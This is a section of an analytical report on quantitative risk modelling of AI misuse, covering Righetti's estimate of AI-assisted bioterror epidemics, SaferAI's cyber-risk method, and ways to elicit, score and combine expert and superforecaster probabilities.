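The model multiplies six numbers. The first four differ by education, so Righetti estimates them separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and for everyone else:

| Parameter | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
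| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

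The estimate of the number of people has the best evidence. Righetti started with about 2,600 relevant American doctorates a year and multiplied by 16 to include earlier graduates, allowing for smaller past classes and faded skills. He then multiplied by 0.6 for the share with enough money and by 3.5 to extend the count from America to the world. This gives roughly 90,000 people, which he raised to 150,000 after comparing it with other sources, some of them private.

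The evidence on laboratory success is much weaker. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own field, and others thought that most novices could succeed. In an earlier study, twelve experts gave highly skilled people a 55% to 75% chance of success and novices at most 5%. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk study also answered questions for Righetti's model, and their answers implied a chance of about 11% for PhDs and 1% for science graduates.

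To get those two figures, Righetti combined forecasts of how long attackers would keep trying with forecasts of how likely they were to succeed after a given time. He checked the forecasts of persistence against records of terrorist plots and against how long people keep up diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. Most of the predicted successes among science graduates came from people who would persist for at least a year. To raise the overall rate much, an AI model would therefore have to help people who now give up after a few months.

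To estimate the chance of overcoming practical obstacles such as arrest, he looked at other plots and crimes. In one database of attempts to acquire unconventional weapons, 10 of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents obtained them. Two of 32 plots against American presidents at least injured the target, and he treated that rate as a lower bound. His upper bound came from a study of elaborate heists, in which 18 of 23 succeeded. These comparisons suggested a chance of about 20% for a typical novice, but he raised the figure to allow for dependence between the steps, since someone who has succeeded in the laboratory is probably more capable than most.

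The number of attempts is even harder to estimate. Past plots suggested about 0.01 a year per million science graduates. Righetti also guessed that attempts worldwide might be about as frequent as publicly listed attempts by Americans to assassinate their president, which gives about 0.1 per million. The survey answers for PhDs were much higher, from about 1 to 100 per million. He thought some people had misread the question, and he treated the answers as an upper limit. The top of that range is implausible because, in the model, 100 attempts per million would mean two attacks by PhDs every year and a deadly epidemic about every two and a half years, and nothing like that has happened. Multiplying the estimates together lets a forecaster see this conflict with the historical record, which she might not notice if she answered each question separately.

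Righetti estimates the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic largely from private conversations with experts, and publishes few details because they could help an attacker. The estimate of the number of deaths comes from the history of natural epidemics.

### Checking the multiplication

The summary table in the GovAI report labels the third parameter as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". But the section that derives it gives almost the same figures as success rates, so the label appears to be a mistake. Multiplying the first three rows, with the third as the share who get through, gives the number of people capable of an attack:

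PhDs: 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 ≈ 20,000

Science graduates: 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 = 52,000

Others: 200 million × 0.001 × 0.26 = 52,000

Multiplying the size of each group by its rate of attempts gives 0.0060, 0.0016 and 0.0005 attempts a year, or 0.0081 in total. One attempt in five causes an epidemic, so the annual probability of an epidemic is 0.16%, close to Righetti's published 0.15%. PhDs are a sixth of the capable people but make three-quarters of the attempts.

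Reading the row as the share stopped gives 0.18%, which is also close to the published baseline, so the baseline doesn't show which reading is right. The two readings give clearly different results when AI makes many more science graduates capable, a case where the published risk is 1.05%. Reading the row as the share who get through gives 1.1%, and reading it as the share stopped gives 2.7%.

The GovAI report also gives different values for people without a PhD: 26% in the detailed tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 50% would raise the baseline only to 0.20%, but would raise the risk with AI help from 1.1% to 2.0%.

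Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 expected deaths a year, but the published figure is about 2,000. The two differ because Righetti used Monte Carlo simulation instead of simply multiplying the six values in the table. He gave each parameter a range, and a computer drew one value from each range, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times. His headline figures are the medians of the results.

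A few enormous outcomes can pull the average far above the median. If an epidemic is equally likely to kill 100,000, 1 million or 10 million people, the median is 1 million but the average is 3.7 million. Righetti's range for deaths runs from 100,000 to 10 million. With the lognormal distribution he generally used, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that range has a median of 1 million and an average of about 2.7 million. So the 2.5 million in the table is probably an average. Multiplying 0.15% by the median instead gives 1,500 deaths a year, much closer to the simulated result.

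A government comparing the cost of a safeguard with the lives it would save needs the average number of deaths, because rare, huge epidemics have little effect on the median. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths is 146 to 35,000. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its average is about 8,000, four times the median he reports.

### What two AI capabilities would add

Righetti then asks what would happen if AI crossed two capability thresholds before developers or governments added any new safeguards. AI would cross the first, for laboratory skill, if a randomised trial showed that access to AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. The laboratory trial described earlier found no significant uplift. AI would cross the second, for planning, if plans that science graduates made with its help received an average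 score of at least 7 out of 9 from judges appointed by the American national security community. In a 2023 RAND study, teams using only the internet averaged 3.5.

If AI crossed both, the median annual probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Median deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Using an official US value of $8.75 million per life, Righetti puts the cost of the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion a year. The 12,000 figure is a difference between medians, so it probably understates the increase in average deaths, which is about 50,000 by the same rough lognormal calculation.

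The sevenfold increase is less uncertain than either probability because both calculations use the same uncertain estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how often an attack would spread. If there are more would-be attackers than Righetti thinks, both probabilities are too low. The overlap between the two ranges therefore doesn't mean the capabilities might add nothing.

A trial would measure only part of that increase. Making Righetti's changes one at a time, with the values in his tables, gives:

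| Change, added to those above it | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' laboratory success doubles to 40% | 0.59% |
| Other people's laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Willingness to try doubles among everyone except PhDs | 1.14% |

The first change, the trial result, accounts for about a third of the increase. The other three are Righetti's own judgments. He reasoned that AI good enough to teach science graduates would also help PhDs, and that more people would attempt an attack if they thought they would succeed. Doubling willingness adds 0.45 points, nearly half of the total. That amount depends on the order in which the changes are applied, because doubling willingness matters more once many people are capable. Righetti says such interactions are hard to measure, but warns that leaving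 them out could greatly understate the risk.

The planning threshold doesn't directly change any number in the table. Righetti assumed that AI would help people overcome practical obstacles, but that the additional people who succeed in the laboratory with AI would be less able than those who succeed without it. He judged that these effects roughly cancel, so he left the 26% unchanged. A reader who thinks AI would help more with planning would expect a larger increase.

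The model also can't take a VCT score as input, so a developer whose AI matches top virologists on that test still has to guess what the result implies about novices in a laboratory. Righetti notes that in practice evaluators could use several tests together to decide whether AI had reached one of his scenarios.

He also considered a third capability, in which AI helps identify a virus likely to spread as COVID-19 did. Adding it would raise the annual probability only to 1.3%, but it would raise median deaths to 52,000 because he assumed the resulting epidemics would be deadlier.

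### What the reviewers changed

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti had looked for specialists with differing views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in its biorisk study. Reviewers read a draft of his reasoning and were advised to spend about five hours on their forecasts. They gave a range for each parameter, saw what the model calculated from their answers, and could then give a different overall forecast. Afterwards they saw a summary of one another's answers and could revise their own. Their median forecasts, with the medians of their 5% and 95% limits in brackets, were:

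| | Annual risk now | With both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| The six specialists | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |

The specialists expected the capabilities to triple the risk, whereas Righetti expected a sevenfold increase. They estimated that AI would raise the number of people capable of an attack from 75,000 to 350,000, while he estimated a rise from 89,000 to 981,000.

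The superforecasters thought, more than Righetti did, that people would be willing to attempt an attack. The difference was modest overall, but their range for science graduates was about three times as high as his. Both groups thought the chance of an attack spreading depended on the attacker's training, whereas he used 20% for everyone. These differences were small compared with the disagreement among individual reviewers. For some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's.

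The similar medians only weakly support Righetti's numbers. The reviewers saw his estimates before giving their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. The superforecasters had also taken part in the survey that supplied some of his evidence. The review can't show whether superforecasters or specialists gave better estimates, because one group had five people, the other had six, and there are no outcomes to score.

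The biorisk study is another comparison, though not an independent one. Its median expert put the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, twice Righetti's figure for lone attackers. Righetti uses a lower cut-off of 10,000 deaths, but this makes little difference because he gives only about a 5% chance that such an epidemic would kill fewer than 100,000. The two estimates are consistent if lone attackers account for about half of the total risk. A reader who thinks that share is too high has reason to doubt at least one of the estimates.

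### SaferAI's method

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a more general method in December 2025. Murray and colleagues intend it for modeling the risks of cyberattacks, biological and other unconventional weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. They don't claim it works for diffuse harms such as job losses, which build up through many indirect effects.

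The analysts first choose scenarios that together represent a field of risk, each combining a type of attacker, target and method. For each scenario, they estimate four factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. They then choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores, and ask experts how each factor would change at different scores. Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' ranges into a distribution of annual damage.

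*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur attacks to operations by well-resourced groups. It divides each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics. Its indicators are Cybench, the set of hacking challenges mentioned earlier, and BountyBench, a test based on flaws in real software.

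The invented figures below show how the finished model would work for one type of attack:

| | No AI | AI solves the medium tasks | AI solves every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 110 | 130 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected annual damage | $50 million | $79 million | $172 million |

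When a company releases a model that solves every task, an analyst can read the last column without reconvening the experts. This is the method's main practical advantage, since panels are slow and AI developers release new models every few months. But the column's accuracy depends on how well the experts guessed in advance what criminals would do with such a model.

Murray and colleagues' malware survey, described earlier, was an early version of this mapping that covered one step of one attack. The newer work also estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts they make and the damage they cause. AI might raise any of these even without making an individual attack more likely to succeed.

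In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated a higher total risk with the best AI available at the time of the experiments than with no AI. The estimates were higher still for AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. Murray and colleagues found no single explanation for the increase. AI added to risk through all four factors, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they published so that other experts could say which ones they dispute.

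Nearly all of the estimated AI effect rests on judgment. The baseline figures draw on reports of past attacks and on case studies, and one specialist reviewed each scenario. The benchmark scores are measurements, but experts, or in most scenarios AI systems playing the part of experts, estimated how a given score would change criminals' behaviour. Nine cybersecurity specialists gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, so it was widest for the most capable AI.

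Estimates could be tested in cybersecurity, where attacks are common and cause large losses every year. If a risk model predicted that AI would multiply these losses by ten and they barely changed, that would reveal an error in the model. Murray and colleagues concede that few data so far link realised harm directly to AI. They note that the lack of recent attacks with biological weapons sets an upper limit on the risk, but that limit is too loose to check a figure such as Righetti's 0.15%.

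Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that multiplies the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. Wisakanto and colleagues report the results in broad bands of odds instead of as single percentages. This better reflects how little they know, but two models whose risks differ severalfold can fall in the same band.

### The problem of a thinking adversary

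Unlike a pump failure in a power station, a terrorist attack involves deliberate choices, and this difference led to a long dispute over a 2006 model from the US Department of Homeland Security. The department had ranked biological threats using an event tree in which experts assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices, such as which agent to use and what to attack. In 2008, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that the department correct the model's deficiencies before using it for decisions. One of its main objections was that the model treated the choices of intelligent adversaries as chance events. The committee urged the department to try models in which terrorists choose whatever best serves their goals.

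The mistake matters most when a government uses the model to decide what to defend. Suppose attackers can take one of two routes, with a 20% chance of success on the first and 10% on the second. Analysts believe that 80% of attackers would take the first, so they estimate the average chance of success at 18%. The government then tightens security until the first route works only 2% of the time. If the analysts leave the 80% unchanged, they calculate that the average has fallen to 3.6%, an 80% reduction in risk. But attackers who notice the new security will switch to the second route, where their chance of success is 10%, so the real reduction is only 44%.

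AI safeguards raise the same problem, since an attacker can switch to another company's model. An analyst who assumes attackers won't switch will overstate the benefit of one company's safeguards, although those safeguards may still delay some attackers or stop the less determined ones.

Defenders of probabilistic models reasonably answer part of this objection by saying that a probability can describe the analyst's uncertainty about what an attacker will choose without implying that the attacker chooses at random. Barry Ezell and colleagues took this position in a 2010 article on terrorism risk. Superforecasters use probability the same way when they estimate the chance that a president will resign. The analyst has to revise the probability whenever a new defence would change the attacker's mind. In the example, the 80% would fall to near zero.

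Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox answered that this may not be enough, because attackers can have information that the analyst lacks. An attacker who has found an unguarded route will take it, even if a well-calibrated expert thinks that route unlikely. Brown and Cox recommend choosing defences that work reasonably well across many possible attacker choices, instead of the defence that looks best under a single set of probabilities.

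Modelling the attacker's decision directly is also hard, because the analyst has to guess what the attacker wants, what he knows and how carefully he plans. These guesses may be reasonable for a state weapons programme but are less so for lone attackers. Righetti cites research showing that terrorists often don't act strategically and that many lone attackers are incompetent. A model of a perfectly rational attacker could overstate the danger from such people, or lead defenders to prepare for sophisticated attacks that these people would never attempt.

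Righetti partly allows for adaptation by doubling people's willingness to attempt an attack once AI makes success more likely. The objection is weaker against his baseline, which assumes today's defences, because past behaviour already reflects how attackers respond to them. It is much stronger against his estimate of what AI adds. Nearly half of that increase comes from the doubling, which is a guess about how people who have never attempted such an attack would react to a technology that does not exist yet.

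More laboratory research won't improve that guess. Superforecasters' experience with political questions may be relevant, but the survey gave little reason for confidence, since some answers implied frequent attacks that have not happened. Public records also miss some plots. About eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti the true number was more than ten a year. He thinks government agencies, which can see secret records of failed and abandoned plots, are better placed than outside researchers to narrow the estimate.

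## Choosing forecasters, drawing out small probabilities and combining them

Analysts would have to rely on people's judgment for most of the numbers in a risk model, even if they had access to secret records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, see this reliance partly as a way to make up for capability tests that don't measure what risk models need. The model's results therefore depend on whom analysts ask, how they ask and how they combine the answers.

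### Superforecasters, domain experts and mixed panels

The main argument for using superforecasters is that they were well calibrated in IARPA's tournament. Their habit of starting from base rates also helps them avoid overrating vivid but unlikely scenarios, and they have less at stake in the answer. A virologist may find it hard to give a low number after warning about engineered pandemics for years, or a high one if their laboratory would face new rules. Karger and colleagues expect generalists to predict better than specialists, who they think raise more false alarms about events that fit their theories and are slower to notice when events don't fit.

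However, Hadshar points out that there is little evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, distant dates or events unlike those in the past. Even a one-year forecast of an AI-assisted epidemic concerns a technical subject and an event with no close precedent.

Domain experts know how things work, so they can recognise an estimate that makes no sense. Murray and colleagues tested this by asking a cybersecurity specialist to review twelve probabilities for a risk model, after secretly falsifying three of them along with the written reasons. The specialist objected to all three. Someone who knew less about hacking might have accepted a plausible explanation for a wrong number. But the test involved only one specialist and three errors, and spotting a wrong estimate is easier than making an accurate forecast.

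Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The workshop report rates domain experts as the most valid source of estimates, but they are scarce, and those who also understand AI development are rarer still. The participants thought meaningful estimates required knowledge of both the domain and AI development. They noted that some superforecasters could compete with specialists on certain tasks, but doubted this would hold for new and highly technical questions. Jackson and colleagues leave open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much a given AI ability helps with one step of a cyberattack.

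Such a question is hard for a generalist because there is no base rate. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI helped an attacker. The forecaster has to know why attackers fail at that step and whether a language model would remove the obstacle. Superforecasters have more to offer on the number of criminal groups and how often they attack, which are easier to estimate from past cases. Specialists also struggle without data, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, so replacing superforecasters with specialists doesn't fully solve the problem.

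An organiser could put generalist forecasters and specialists on one panel. In 2022, before their own tournament, Karger and colleagues called it "an even-money bet" whether mixed teams would beat teams of only generalists or only specialists. They expected specialists to be better at proposing early warning signs, even if generalists made the better forecasts. Murray and colleagues have specialists supply the numbers and superforecasters question the specialists' reasons during the discussion. This uses superforecasters' skill at finding weak arguments without requiring them to know how malware works. Running the same panel with and without the superforecasters would show whether they improve the estimates.

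The makeup of a panel also depends on who is willing to take part. In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers note that 51% of the experts dropped out of the 2022 tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader suggests that spending months on such a project was a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, so the experts who took part may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader proposes a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields, recruited on similar terms.

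Forecasts in the tournament were also highly correlated across topics, so people who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. Some may have thought that AI would make the other dangers worse, but a general attitude to danger could produce the same pattern. If it did, ten people who share that attitude provide much less information than ten independent forecasters would.

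Forecasters with good records don't always give low estimates of AI risk. Another reader noticed that several forecasters whom Scott Alexander had singled out for strong performance gave higher estimates than the average superforecaster. The reader conceded that the sample was very small and that confirmation bias might be part of why they noticed the pattern.

### Weighting experts by test questions

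An organiser can also measure experts' accuracy directly. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts answer test questions from their own field. The organiser already knows the answers or will soon learn them. For each question, the experts give a range they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The organiser then gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time and are narrow enough to be informative. Experts who do badly may get no weight.

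Suppose one expert's ranges contain the true value on 18 of 20 test questions and another's on only nine. A well-calibrated expert would score nine or fewer less than once in a million such tests. If the first expert then puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.1% and the second puts it at 1%, the average is 0.55% with equal weights and 0.19% with 90% of the weight on the first expert.

Cooke's method, like the selection of superforecasters, rewards accuracy instead of reputation. But Cooke's test questions come from the specialists' own field, so the method can find specialists who also judge uncertainty well. The test questions may, however, be unlike the real one. A virologist might give excellent ranges for laboratory success rates and still be unable to tell a 0.1% risk of an epidemic from a 1% risk. Murray and colleagues give every expert equal weight, which avoids the need for test questions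 but gives a badly calibrated expert as much influence as a well-calibrated one.

### From briefing to revised estimate

Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA, for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", which is a version of the Delphi method with more open discussion. It starts with a briefing in which the organisers give the experts a precisely worded question, along with base rates, incident reports and similar historical cases. Because many specialists have little practice in stating probabilities, the organisers also provide forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises.

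Each expert then makes an estimate in private, because the first or most senior speaker might otherwise pull the others towards one number. Each estimate includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies within that range. Confidence matters because two experts could both give a range of 1% to 5%, with one 90% sure of it and the other only 50%.

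Next, the experts explain and discuss their estimates. This helps the group learn whether two people disagree about the facts or have read the question differently. An expert may also know of an obstacle that nobody else has considered. Group pressure is still a danger. Karger and colleagues found that even teams of superforecasters struggled to use standard checks on conformity, such as appointing a devil's advocate.

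After the discussion, each expert can revise their first estimate, and the organisers combine only the final estimates. The experts don't have to agree. An expert who has learned a new fact should usually change her estimate, but she may have good reason to keep it if she has learned only that others disagree.

Slow exchanges can undermine this stage. One participant in the 2022 tournament, commenting under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a pandemic question. Other participants often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten most of the reasoning. This person thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging, and another participant wanted calls instead of comment threads. The format may therefore be part of the reason neither side persuaded the other.

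Murray and colleagues say the full procedure can take experts up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. With 30 parameters, five levels of AI capability and two rounds, each expert would make 300 estimates, each consisting of four numbers. The organisers reduce the load by leaving out parameters that AI could barely change, such as steps at which attackers already succeed more than 85% of the time.

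### How people handle very small probabilities

Karger and colleagues warn that people tend to overweight a tiny probability when a question draws their attention to it, and to underweight or ignore it otherwise. A survey about catastrophes always draws attention to them, so its answers may be too high, while an official who is never asked about the same risk may keep treating it as zero.

The format of the question can also change the answer greatly. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the Institute surveyed members of the public who, according to Williams, were college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages and about one in 15 million when they answered as "1 in N". The first figure is 750,000 times the second. An Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, said the size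 of the effect surprised the team.

The format may not be the whole cause, because the question also gave examples of other probabilities, and the very small ones may have lowered people's answers. One reader proposed an experiment to separate the two explanations. Some people would answer in percentages after seeing examples of rare events, such as a newborn becoming US president, while others would answer as "1 in N" after seeing examples of common events, such as a coin landing heads. If the percentage group still gave answers near 5%, the format would be the likely cause, but if their answers were much lower, the examples would be the likely cause.

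*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than "1 in 20". Yet in the Institute's survey, the "1 in N" format produced lower estimates. Another reader of the announcement suggests how both could be true. If "1 in 1,000" feels larger than 0.1%, someone who wants to express "possible but extremely unlikely" will choose a lower probability in the "1 in N" format. This could explain the direction of the effect, but a factor of 750,000 seems too large for it to be the only cause.

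The evidence is mixed on whether people understand probabilities or frequencies better. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a weather experiment in which people understood probabilities better, contrary to earlier research. In another experiment, people had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they saw the probability of winds above that speed, but far more when they saw the probability of winds below it. An organiser who wants to know the risk of an epidemic should therefore ask for the probability that one will happen, not the probability that none will.

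The Institute's employee expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the format, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that even a much smaller effect could matter a great deal. For example, a thousandfold drop would take the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.38% to about one in 260,000. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Institute says it still wants to study, among other topics, better ways of drawing out low-probability forecasts.

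An organiser can ask each forecaster for both formats and query any answers that don't match. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving numbers in several formats and not comparing "1 in N" figures with different denominators. The median expert's two forecasts in the biorisk study would then be written as 0.3% (3 in 1,000) and 1.5% (15 in 1,000), which are easier to compare than 1 in 333 and 1 in 67.

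Karger and colleagues suggest avoiding tiny numbers where possible. An organiser could ask which death toll from an epidemic has a 1% chance of being exceeded, instead of asking for the probability that an epidemic kills more than 100,000 people. Conditional trees also help, because a forecaster who gives three successive steps chances of 20%, 10% and 5% arrives at 0.1% without judging so small a number directly. Karger and colleagues also want forecasters to practise on simulated problems and check that their answers are consistent. Someone who gives 0.3% for any human-caused epidemic, but 0.2% for an attack and 0.2% for an accident, has to change at least one of these figures, because the last two add up to 0.4%.

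A very low forecast also has to allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an argument implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 0.1% if it is. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and the possible flaw accounts for nearly all of it. Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case for this reasoning. It also applies to the superforecasters' median of one in a million for extinction from AI by 2030. To defend that number, a forecaster needs both good evidence that the risk is low and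 strong reasons to think she hasn't misunderstood AI.

### Why ordinary scoring barely rewards care

Forecasters have little incentive to estimate small probabilities carefully if the organiser uses the Brier score, where lower is better. When the true risk is p and the forecast is q, the error adds (q − p)² to the expected score. Saying 1% when the true risk is 0.1% adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081. Saying 59% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.0081, a hundred times as much. A forecaster who wants a good total score should therefore spend her time on the more likely events, even though a tenfold error in the probability of a catastrophe could change a decision.

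Karger and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring, in which the score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The expected costs of the same errors are:

| True probability | Forecast | Cost, Brier score | Cost, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 0.0081 | 0.0165 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |

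The logarithmic rule penalizes a forecast of 0.1% when the true risk is 1% nearly as much as the error on the even-chance event, and about twice as much as a forecast of 1% when the true risk is 0.1%. A forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset.

Some researchers would penalise underestimates more than overestimates, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. Karger and colleagues reject this because forecasters could then earn more by exaggerating. They argue that if officials consider only risks above 1%, researchers should educate the officials rather than inflate the forecasts. Officials can still give missed dangers more weight than false alarms.

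Scoring rules cannot work for forecasts of human extinction, since extinction would leave nobody to apply them. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a warning that some Metaculus users have joked about giving extinction a low probability because they would never be scored if it happened.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the Institute used for the tournament's long-range questions, can score forecasts before the outcome is known. In the version Karger and colleagues describe, an organiser randomly assigns skilled forecasters to two separate teams. Each team tries to predict the other's median forecast and can learn its score within days, even if the question is about 2100.

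Because the teams can't talk to each other, each has a reason to study the evidence. But they could also do well if both gave an obvious round number, such as 1%, without doing any research. Karger and colleagues therefore want rules that discourage collusion and lazy guessing.

They report that in their earlier tests, reciprocal scores correlated highly with scores based on real outcomes, at least over short periods. Hadshar cautions that it is unclear whether this holds for long-range forecasts. The tests could use only questions whose answers soon became known, and reciprocal scoring is least needed for those.

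Selecting forecasters by reciprocal score could greatly change a panel's answer. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, but it was 3% among the five with the best reciprocal scores. Among superforecasters, selecting by reciprocal score lowered the median only from 2.13% to 1.82%.

Reciprocal scoring can also reward agreement on an error. Suppose both teams believe a risk is 0.1%, but a member of one team finds evidence that it is really 2%. If she can't share the evidence with the other team, her best prediction of that team's median forecast is still 0.1%. She would lose points by predicting 2%, although that is the right answer.

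The virology result that surprised most participants in the Institute's biorisk study shows how this could happen. Under reciprocal scoring, anyone who correctly predicted in early 2025 that AI would match top virologists within months would have scored badly. In the 2022 tournament, a dissenter could at least state her real view in her own forecast, and the prizes for written arguments gave her a reason to share her evidence.

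Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They think this is a more serious problem for forecasts of a policy's effects, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy.

### Combining the answers

The organiser still has to turn the panel's revised answers into one number. Suppose five forecasters put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, and a company has promised to keep the risk below 1%. Three common rules give:

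| Rule | Combined forecast | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.3% | Yes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.32% | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.3% | No |

To find the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. She then converts the result back into a probability.

The median is the safest choice if some answers may be careless or strategic. If the most worried forecaster said 90% instead of 10%, the median would stay at 0.3%, while the geometric mean of odds would rise to 0.77% and the arithmetic mean to 18%. But the median would also stay at 0.3% if she said 90% because she alone knew about a real plot.

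The geometric mean of odds uses everyone's answer and treats differences as ratios, so moving from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as moving from 1% to 10%. That suits forecasters who disagree by factors of ten. However, it gives extremely low estimates a lot of influence. If the lowest forecast fell from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the combined forecast would drop from 0.32% to 0.13%, whereas the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single forecast of zero would make the combined forecast zero.

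The arithmetic mean is right if exactly one of the five forecasters is working from the correct view of the world and each is equally likely to be the one. If an epidemic kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is then about 2,300 deaths a year, compared with 300 using the median. But the highest forecast contributes 2 of the 2.3 percentage points, so the result depends mainly on whether that forecast deserves a fifth of the weight. The arithmetic mean is reasonable when the forecasters hold rival theories that nobody can rule out, but less suitable when they share a theory and differ mainly because small probabilities are hard to judge.

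Murray and colleagues use a form of the arithmetic mean in their simulations. For each of many runs, they pick one expert at random and take all the inputs from that expert's answers. This keeps each expert's assumptions together. If they combined one expert's estimate of the number of attackers with another's estimate of the attackers' chance of success, the run could describe a world that neither expert believed in.

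The Good Judgment Project's algorithms also pushed combined forecasts towards 0% or 100%. This makes sense when forecasters have different evidence, because together they know more than any one of them. For rare events, however, the result depends on the starting point, which is the probability that the forecast is pushed away from. Suppose the organiser increases the forecast's distance from the starting point by half, measured in log odds. A combined forecast of 0.32% falls to 0.018% if the starting point is 50%. It rises to 0.57% if the starting point is a base rate of 0.1%, because the forecasters had found reasons to think the risk was above the base rate. A method that worked for elections could therefore make a catastrophe forecast about 30 times too low.

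Analysts face similar choices when they combine several risk models. Weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that AI risk modellers could learn from this. But with no past catastrophes to test the models against, analysts have little basis for setting the weights. Jackson and colleagues note that the same safeguard may help most under models with very different estimates of the damage, and that this may be enough for choosing between safeguards.

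They also suggest that enforcing a limit on risk may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates. In the example above, that would favour the arithmetic mean or a higher figure. The company should choose its rule before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise, it could pick one that keeps it within the limit. It should also publish the individual answers, so that outsiders can see that one of its five forecasters put the risk at ten times the limit.

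## Checking forecasters against what happened

Publishing every forecaster's answer shows how much a panel disagrees, but not who is right. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, and even yearly forecasts of a deadly epidemic would take lifetimes to check. However, researchers can score the same people on related questions that resolve sooner. In 2022, Karger and colleagues recommended that tournaments do this, holding forecasters strictly accountable for short-term accuracy while trying new ways to advance the long-term debates.

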